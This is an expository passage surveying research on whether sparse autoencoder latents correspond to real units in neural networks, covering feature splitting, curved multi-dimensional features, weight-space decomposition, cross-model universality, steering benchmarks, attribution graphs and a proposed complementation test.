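A latent that returns in every dictionary can still be a poor unit. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, an October 2026 study of more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang looked separately at the latents that account for the largest share of total activity. The labels of these dominant latents were slightly worse than those of the rest. A language model given only a latent's label tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. It got the order right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent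 for the rest, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Two of the seven SAE designs did not show this difference clearly.

The evidence for duplication is stronger. Latents in the dominant quarter typically had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates (latents with an overlap above 0.7) as the average active latent. In one dictionary for Pythia 160M, for example, a latent that responded to "the" had an overlap of 0.74 with one that responded to possessives such as "whose". At least one of the two fired at 366 places in the text, but they fired together at only 7. When Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction at places where neither was active, the score for "aim" as the next word usually rose by a similar amount.

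This pattern has been called *feature sharding*, because one direction seems to have been broken up by context. The two latents might count as a single feature if features are identified by their effects. Alternatively, the network may distinguish "the" from "whose" at an earlier layer and then use both for the same purpose. In that case, the two latents would reflect a real difference in their causes, though not in their effects.

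Absorption is only one way a latent can miss texts it should respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured such misses in general by giving a language model 15 short passages that activated a latent and asking it to write 10 similar ones. The model was not shown the latent's label, so a vague label could not affect what it wrote. A latent's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

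In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had highly accurate labels. But 82 of these, or about 6 percent, fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Badly written passages do not seem to explain this, because people who did not know where each passage came from judged 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated it.

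Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures may be too high, because the test left out latents that were rarely active or needed more context than a short passage provides. In the largest dictionaries, it left out about 79 percent of the latents sampled.

### Are the units artifacts or imprecise measurements?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. The training objective gives some support to the stronger claim that SAEs create their units. Dorrell showed that this objective can split categories that the network represents perfectly well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an artificial example in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary of two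 latents. A larger dictionary can therefore have a lower loss without being more accurate.

*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity objective, which treats each activation separately and so does not encourage an SAE to use the same latent for the same property every time. Adding a term that favours consistency across inputs reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction. If changing the loss can remove a split, the network did not make that split necessary.

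Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for the other reading in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions, or "atoms", from a very large fixed set, and that the atoms occur in varied combinations. They then prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms should still learn the most common ones, provided the SAE can use a suitable number of latents at once.

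Their example is a person who usually sees a tree beside a pavement and wants to describe the view in as few words as possible. If the person had a single word for "tree and pavement", they would have to add a word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would work just as well. A good small vocabulary should therefore contain many of the same words as a larger one.

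Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents. The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary has room for both it and its narrower versions, and in some cases this happened.

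These results and the finding that larger dictionaries agree less could both be right if SAEs reliably find common features but divide up rare ones in arbitrary ways. Paulo and Belrose counted all the latents in a large dictionary, whereas Peng and colleagues asked whether the latents from a small dictionary survived in larger ones. This explanation would also fit the GPT-2 experiment, where the unstable latents were active less often.

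The return of broad latents also seems to conflict with Dorrell's proof that no optimal dictionary has one latent for all dogs and another for labradors. This may be because the losses differ. Dorrell's argument relies on a penalty that falls when fewer latents are active. Peng and colleagues instead allow a fixed number of active latents, so using fewer doesn't lower the loss. If this is right, whether a dictionary has a latent for dogs depends partly on which sparsity rule the researcher chooses, even if the network represents dogs in the same way.

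Both readings are therefore probably partly right. The SAE strongly influences how many latents there are and where one ends and another begins. But half of the latents in one dictionary reappear in almost every other dictionary, and this happens far less in a network with random weights. Both findings would be hard to explain if SAEs invented everything. The evidence from embedding models is weaker because, as with planted features, no later layer uses the activations.

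Gene maps had stronger support because microscope evidence independently backed them. Training 96 SAEs is more like repeating the same cross 96 times, since all 96 could learn "blue square" even if the network represents "blue" and "square" separately. To rule this out, researchers need a method that does not rely on sparsity, such as tracing how the weights produce and use a direction, as they did for modular addition.

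## Curved and multi-dimensional features, and comparison between networks

When SAEs trained with different seeds cover the same space with different directions, the network's unit may be the space itself. Researchers have found several cases in which a group of directions seems to work as one unit. They have also compared separately trained networks, since a unit that appears in many of them is less likely to be an accident of one network.

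### A circle for the days of the week

Two numbers that a network stores side by side may be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature *reducible* if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts. The parts must be either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like directions for different breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is *irreducible*. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the team measured how close each candidate came.

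Suppose a network spaces the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The two coordinates depend on each other, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and they remain dependent however we rotate the circle. No straight line passes through more than two of the days, so we can't describe most of them with one coordinate while the other stays at zero.

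An SAE could represent every point in this plane with a few latents, but it would often need two at once. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so the SAE tends to learn many similar latents that each cover part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with high overlap and examined each group. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and the language model Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

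To test whether a model uses its circle, researchers asked it questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and guessing would get about 7. They then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and, to remove any other trace of Monday, replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, so having a circle does not show that a network calculates with it.

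Seven separate latents, one for each day, could reproduce much of this. But they would leave out the order of the days unless we also recorded how their directions are arranged, which would amount to describing the circle. The circle also helps with new inputs. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday.

A weakness of the definition is that it depends on the sample of text as well as on the network. Latitude and longitude might be independent over towns in general, but for towns around a round lake they would form a circle and count as irreducible, even though the network had not changed. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and do not know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

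### Counting characters along a curve

Emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to work out from tokens alone when to start a new line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published online in October 2025, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Ten latents, from a dictionary of 10 million, tracked the number of characters since the last line break. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The model's average activations at each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95 percent of their variance. The ten latents marked points on this curve, and combinations of neighbouring latents approximated the rest.

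Because the counts lie along a curve, a direction can point at the stretch from 40 to 50 and give its highest reading there, which lets a unit with a threshold detect "between 40 and 50 characters". If the counts lay along a straight line, the reading in any direction would only rise or only fall as the count grew, so the unit could detect "more than 40" but not "between 40 and 50". A simple linear formula also predicted the count from the activations, with 98.5 percent of the variance explained. From that result alone, someone could have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

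The model does use this six-dimensional space. Removing it harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In a finer test, the line had reached 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. When the team set only these six dimensions to their average values for other character counts, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

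Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object. The curve makes some steps easier to follow. For example, *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the limit is near. Described with latents, the same step becomes a great many small interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But researchers can draw such a curve only if they already know which quantity to measure.

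*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's activations with an idealised helix. The helix accounted for 69 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent when the range extended to 300. Training the model to follow the helix raised the first figure to 93 percent, but that model misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average. A model trained on the task itself matched the helix less closely, at 73 percent, but its average error was only 4.6 characters. The helix therefore seems to approximate whatever the model uses.

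### Units in the weights

A trained network's weights stay the same while its activations change with every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the argument that, if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there rather than in the activations.

The weights of a layer form a table *W* that turns one list of numbers into another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table as a sum of simple pieces:

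$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c\vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads its input along one direction, $\vec{V}_c$, and writes the result along another, $\vec{U}_c$. There are endless ways to divide a table like this, so the method looks for pieces that meet four requirements:

1. Together, the pieces add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged. During training, the method searches for the most damaging combination and penalises the damage.
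4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The first and third requirements should discourage feature splitting. Suppose a single weight of 1 passes on a signal for punctuation, and we try to split it into piece A for commas and piece B for question marks. The network must work with A alone on a comma and with B alone on a question mark, so A and B must each be 1. They then add up to 2 instead of 1, so the split is not allowed. An SAE has no such restriction, since its latents do not have to add up to anything fixed.

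Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It produced less splitting than methods based on activations, and the pieces were about as easy to interpret. One pair of pieces, for example, detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". The team also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions. Earlier versions, such as the one in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), had not been applied to a full language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) has since reduced the computation needed by looking only for mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, though this misses any mechanism active only on other inputs.

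These pieces are probably the closest thing in a network to Moss's gene-D, because researchers can identify them by what they read and write before labeling them. But the method assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and it may merge mechanisms that always work together, as Sturtevant did with two of his factors. Bushnaq and colleagues note that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The model is also tiny by current standards.

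### One rotation between two networks

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to share them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different seed. Pythia-70m is a language model with about 70 million parameters. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than using the average activation every time.

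McCann then calculated the single rotation that best aligned two versions' activations on the same text. After this correction, the first version's SAE accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the second version's activations. The rotations looked random. In an online summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann proposes that two networks have the same feature if some rotation matches their activation spaces.

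Good reconstruction is weak evidence of this. In a smaller network, McCann found that an SAE could account for 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. A rotation might therefore restore the reconstruction just by lining up the directions in which activations vary most, without matching individual latents. A more informative test is whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both networks. In the Pythia models, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is still far from a match.

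Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When each version had its own SAE, the best matches between their directions had an average overlap of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers without any rotation. If the axes differed at random, a direction's best match among about 4,000 others in 512 dimensions would typically have an overlap of only about 0.16. Perhaps the SAEs began from the same random values and their directions moved little during training. The overlap would then come from the SAEs and would not be evidence about the networks. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by starting each SAE from different random values.

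The networks' mechanisms matched less well than their activations. In the smaller network, McCann used the effects of removing parts of one version to predict the effects of removing the corresponding parts of another. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, and no rotation brought the weights close together. Units in the weights may therefore be good candidates for the parts of a single network but not for parts that many networks share.

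### Dictionaries for several networks

A rotation cannot connect networks whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several networks at once, giving each network its own encoder and decoder. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues did this for three image models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). During training, they encoded an image's activations from one model and used the resulting latents to reconstruct its activations in all three.

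More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired about equally often in all three models, and the latents that most often fired in all three together also contributed most to the reconstructions. Some latents fired mainly in one model. DinoV2, which is trained by comparing different views and crops of an image, had its own latents for lines that converge in the distance. But when the team trained a separate SAE on each model, only 23 to 38 percent of the shared latents had a match with an overlap above 0.5. Some of this shortfall is expected, because even two SAEs trained on the same network learn many different latents. The rest could be shared features that separate SAEs miss, or units that joint training created.

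In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a shared dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, all from different developers. It explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate SAEs did. When the 128 most active latents for a token were selected separately for each model, about 59 appeared in all four sets. Clear labels written for one model also tended to fit the others, though only a minority of latents had clear labels. The models seem to use the latents less similarly, since a score for each latent's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

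Some of this agreement comes from the training method, which rewards the encoders for choosing the same latents. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that methods of this kind give matching concepts the same index, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two differently designed language models trained separately from scratch and concluded that the standard joint method overestimates what models share when their activations differ substantially.

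### Whether large models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Studies of this idea usually give two networks the same inputs, or matching pictures and captions, and compare how the networks arrange them.

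Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two measurement effects can make larger networks look more alike. First, measures that compare the whole arrangement give even unrelated networks a score above zero, and this score grows with the number of dimensions. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

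To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between two networks and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still increasingly matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Chance has little effect on the neighbour measure because, with 1,000 inputs and the ten nearest neighbours of each, unrelated networks would share only about 1 percent of those neighbours.

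Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the selection of the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what networks converge to.

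Even complete convergence between networks would not show which features each one uses. Rotating a network's activations leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so two networks could arrange blue squares and red circles identically even if one has separate units for colour and shape and the other has a unit for each combination. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that without a stronger account of what fixes the meaning of a representation, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation of the world.

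### Common descent and common data

Biologists also find similar units in very different organisms. For example, a gene that controls eye development is called *Pax6* in mice and *eyeless* in flies. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the mouse gene in other parts of a fly's body, and fly eyes grew there. The genes are alike because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists can support such claims with similarities that function does not explain, because many different DNA sequences can specify the same protein. If two species share more of the sequence than the protein requires, they probably inherited it.

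Some networks do have a common ancestor. Developers made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by further training the model that Ognev and colleagues used to build their dictionary. When Ognev and colleagues fitted a new encoder and decoder for the later model without changing the dictionary's list of latents, the dictionary explained 100.6 percent as much variance as that model's own SAE. But Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, reached 101.0 percent, so this measure evidently can't distinguish descendants from unrelated models.

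Similarity between separately trained networks is better compared to convergent evolution, as when octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes because they faced similar problems. The similarity could come from similar architectures, tasks or training data. Architecture alone accounts for some of it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity and trained ones 0.612, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data.

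Training data is probably the most important of these for interpreting features, because developers draw on many of the same web pages. Two networks could both learn a latent for a standard copyright notice because it appears on millions of pages. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose reducing this overlap by training models with the same architecture on one language each, then comparing their latents. If a model trained only on Finnish and another trained only on Swahili both had a latent for plural nouns, shared pages would be an unlikely explanation. Translations, similar subject matter and the shared architecture could still produce some agreement.

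A feature can be a real unit in a network even if other networks lack it, or share it because they were trained on the same data. Recurrence across networks matters more for Elhage and colleagues' definition, which requires that any sufficiently large network would reliably learn the feature. It also matters when an auditor applies a result from one model to another. If ten models trained on the same web pages all have a latent that fires on stories about lying, those latents are not ten independent pieces of evidence about how models deceive people.

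## Experiments that remove or amplify a feature

Finding the same latent in many networks does not show whether any of them uses it. To test this, researchers change the latent while a network is running and see what happens to the output.

### Three kinds of intervention

Suppose a latent has a strength of 3 on one sentence and 8 on another, and never goes above 10 in ordinary text. In *ablation*, researchers set it to 0 on the first sentence. In *steering*, they might raise it to 100. In *swapping*, often called activation patching, they set it to 8, its value on the second sentence. The later layers then run as usual on the altered activations. Because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, researchers often add back what it missed, so that they alter only the chosen latent's contribution.

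If ablation worked perfectly, a change in the output would show that the output depended on the latent for that input. If steering worked perfectly, it would show that later layers respond to the latent's direction as its label suggests. A perfect swap, which replaces the latent's value with its value on another input, would show more than either, because the network itself produces both values. For example, if a latent is the only record of whether a noun is singular or plural, swapping its value should change the form of the verb but not the rest of the sentence.

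But even a perfect swap would not show where one unit ends and another begins. In the network that reads "blue" and "square" separately, an experimenter could switch off a merged latent for "blue square" and switch on one for "red circle". The network would then get both the new colour and the new shape right, although neither latent is one of its units.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known steering experiment, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found a latent active on mistakes in computer code. When they raised it to three times its maximum, the model produced a false error message for working code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the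 fault.

The researchers had chosen the labels by looking only at the inputs that activated each latent, so the match between the labels and the steering effects is impressive. They called it compelling evidence that their interpretations fit how the model uses the latents. However, they steered in contexts where the latents are normally inactive, and at strengths that never occur naturally, including negative values, which a ReLU latent cannot take.

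Steering can make a latent's direction drive a behaviour that the latent never drives in normal use. For example, suppose a later part of the network makes the model talk about bridges whenever the reading along a certain direction exceeds 5. A latent with a maximum strength of 1 has an overlap of 0.6 with that direction. In ordinary text it adds at most 0.6 to the reading, which is too little to pass the threshold if nothing else contributes. When steering raises the latent to ten times its maximum, it adds 6, and the model starts talking about bridges.

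Biologists have the same problem. The extra eyes that grew on flies showed that *Pax6* can start eye development. The evidence that normal eyes depend on the fly's version of the gene came from flies with damaged copies, which often have small eyes or none.

Amplification also tests a feature's label only for strong activity. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response, points out that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that the latent was weakly active for other landmarks. Setting it to ten times its maximum is a poor way to learn what it does at these more typical levels.

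### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer, and reproduced the basic results. One latent responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

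One latent labelled "references to coffee" was active on "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket". The intervention was a useful test because its result agreed with the activity and showed that the label was wrong. The latent could still be a real unit that responds to the letters "coff".

Five latents in one layer had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and checked which latent responded most. The intended latent responded most on only two of the five lists, so the labels were little help in deciding which latent to steer.

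The strength of steering also affected the result. When the researchers steered with a tennis latent at a low setting, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. Tennis appeared only when they doubled the setting. The low setting may have weakened "baseball" without making "tennis" the most likely answer, or the direction may partly represent sport in general, but the output alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

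These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety.

### How well SAEs steer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a larger comparison. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE latents for each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

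$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. Asking the model to include the concept averaged 0.894. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, averaged 0.615. SAEs averaged 0.165, less than the 0.239 for a very simple method called *difference in means*. That method averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and steers along the result.

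Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, so they also used labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept. The chance that a text with the concept outranked one without it rose from about 70 to 92 percent. But the steering score fell slightly to 0.157, so a latent that detects a concept well evidently does not always make the model express it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports a similar divide. Latents in early layers tended to reflect the words in the input, while those in late layers tended to promote words in the output, and few did both. One early latent was active on "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as though "primary" had just appeared in the input. The researchers therefore amplified each latent once on a neutral prompt and kept only those that raised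 the probability of the words their directions should promote.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the strictest filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

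The filter accounts for only part of the gain, since Arad and colleagues scored higher than Wu and colleagues even without it. The filter seems to drop every concept whose latent fails, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave a fuller reply in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the old labels with tags, such as "baseball", from posts in 11 online forums, and matched each tag to the latent whose activity fitted it best. They then applied a version of Arad and colleagues' filter and chose a steering strength for each latent from 20 options. On several forums the SAEs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though they still did worse than prompting.

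Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once. They write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the difference in strength probably explains less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. The tags were also simpler than the old labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. Better matching still seems to have helped, because the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures only the concept. Random latents with their old labels did about as badly as before. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with SAEs from the collection that Ronge and colleagues used.

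AxBench tests how well a typical labelled latent works, while the replies test how well carefully chosen ones work. The results are compatible, and neither is strong evidence on whether features are real, since prompting steers best of all and a prompt is not a unit inside the network.

Successful steering doesn't single out one latent, either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents close to the direction a classifier uses for a concept tend to steer about equally well. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, suggest a reason. If two directions have an overlap of 0.4, pushing 10 units along one also pushes about 4 along the other. To make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests, they usually had to amplify a latent less if it had many close neighbours, although the relationship was weak in some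 models. What looks like the effect of one latent may therefore come partly from the latents around it.

### Attribution graphs

Steering experiments change one feature and measure the final output, so they don't show the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to draw these steps for a single prompt. The method uses a *transcoder*, which is related to the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives a layer's input and predicts that layer's output, so the transcoder's latents stand in for a step of the computation. In the paper's version, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

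They first replaced all the layers of neurons in an 18-layer language model with the transcoder. The result chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right without being very confident. To study one prompt more closely, they made two further changes:

1. They calculated everything the transcoder missed on that prompt and added it back as *error terms*.
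2. They fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, at the values they had in the original model.

The replacement then gives exactly the original's output, but only because of the error terms. An *attribution graph* shows which tokens, latents and error terms contributed to each later latent and to the output. Suppose a latent's total input is 10, with 7 from tokens and earlier latents and 3 from error terms. The graph leaves 30 percent of that input unexplained, since no arrows lead into an error term and researchers can't trace it further. This share varies by latent and prompt. The match on only half of the prompts shows that the missing part often matters. To make a graph readable, researchers also remove about nine-tenths of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by roughly another fifth.

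One graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote their word's first letter in the right position and feed into latents for saying "DAG". The graph does not show why the model attended to those words. "National" appears to matter little, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences attention, which the method leaves out.

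An exact match on one prompt doesn't show that the replacement model works the same way as the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues pushed the original model's activations along a latent's direction and compared the resulting changes in other latents and in the output with the graph's predictions. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports one such check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a pregnant patient with pain, headache and nausea, and the graph ran through latents for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When researchers suppressed those latents, the model's top suggestion for what to ask next became "decreased appetite", which fits its second diagnosis, a disorder of the biliary system.

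This is better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment because the graph starts from latents that are active on the prompt and predicts effects on the steps in between, and those predictions could have failed. But a graph can only divide the computation into the latents its transcoder has learned, so a successful prediction about a group of latents doesn't show that each one is a separate unit.

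### Networks that compensate

Removing a part can have little effect even when the network was using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for the loss of attention heads. The amount of compensation varied between inputs.

Suppose part A of a model adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and other parts add 2. A later part, B, subtracts 1 whenever A is active, to stop the model from becoming overconfident. The score is 4. Removing A also makes B inactive, so the score falls to 2, a drop of only 2 even though A was contributing 3. If another part had added 3 in A's place, the experiment would have shown no damage.

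Other molecules can similarly take over from a deleted gene. If an animal lacks a gene from conception, its cells can adjust throughout development. But a network's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so any compensation must come from parts that formed during training.

Disabling a part can also mislead researchers about its function. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch's brain where sudden silencing disrupts the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so it exaggerated the region's own role. Ablating a feature could similarly put a network into a state that its later layers cannot handle.

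Disabling two parts together can reveal that one backs up the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a region that mice use to plan movements, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. Either side could maintain the plan and help restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone would have established.

### A complementation test for features

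Benzer also worked with pairs, and his test could tell whether two mutations had damaged the same function. A test for features could use the same logic, though nobody appears to have tried it:

1. Choose a prompt and two latents in an early layer, such that removing either one spoils the answer.
2. Run the network with the first latent removed, then again with only the second removed.
3. At a chosen later layer, keep whichever run's value is larger for each latent. This imitates an infected cell, where a product is available if either virus can make it.
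4. Let the network continue from these pooled values. If the right answer returns, each run has supplied what the other lacked, so the latents serve different functions. If it does not, they serve the same function.
5. As a control, remove both latents in one run and pool it with an undamaged run. The answer should return.

For example, take the question of what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found similar circuits for this question in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which first recall the state and then its capital. In a much simplified version, the early latents "Dallas", "state" and "capital" all have strength 1, and later latents follow these rules:

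$$\text{Texas} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Dallas} + \text{state} - 1)$$

$$\text{name a capital} = \text{capital}$$

$$\text{Austin} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Texas} + \text{name a capital} - 1)$$

Removing any one of the early latents reduces "Austin" from 1 to 0. The table shows the results of pooling the runs at "Texas" and "name a capital".

| Removed in run 1 | Removed in run 2 | Pooled "Texas" | Pooled "name a capital" | "Austin" |
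|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "state" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Dallas" | "capital" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "state" | "capital" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Dallas" and "capital" (control) | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Dallas" and "state" fail to complement each other, so they belong to one functional unit, which computes the state. "Capital" belongs to another unit. A unit can therefore include several latents, much as a cistron includes many sites that can mutate. The test does not use labels, so a bad label could not affect the result.

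The test's biggest weakness is that the result depends on the layer chosen in step 3. If we pool the early latents themselves, every pair complements and we count three units, but if we pool at "Austin", no pair does and we count one. Benzer didn't have to choose, because the cell did the pooling. We could address this by trusting only groupings that stay the same across several layers. If the groupings changed at every layer, the result would reflect the experimenter's choice more than the network.

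Overlapping directions could also make the test misleading. Suppose that removing "Dallas" lowers "capital" to 0.7, and vice versa. The pooled values of "Texas" and "name a capital" are then both 0.7, and "Austin" reaches only 0.4. The two latents would seem to share part of their function when they do not. The control would not reveal this error, because its second run is undamaged, so experimenters would need to check what else each removal changes.

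If the network has a backup for a latent, removing that latent alone will not spoil the answer, so the test cannot begin. Experimenters could look for the backup by removing latents in pairs, then disable it in both runs. Pooling could also preserve something harmful, such as a latent for "unknown city" that activates only when "Dallas" is missing and stops the model from answering. The control should detect this, as Benzer's control detected mutations that interfered with growth. Training a flexible rule for pooling would be the wrong way to fix such problems, because a flexible enough rule could make any grouping succeed, as with unrestricted mappings in causal abstraction.

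Finally, the groups might be inconsistent. If "name a capital" also needed the "state" latent, "state" would fail to complement both "Dallas" and "capital", even though those two complement each other. Alternative splicing causes the same inconsistency in genes. Occasional cases would suggest that two units share a part. If most latents behaved this way at every layer, that would be evidence that the network's computation is not divided into separate units of the kind the test can detect.

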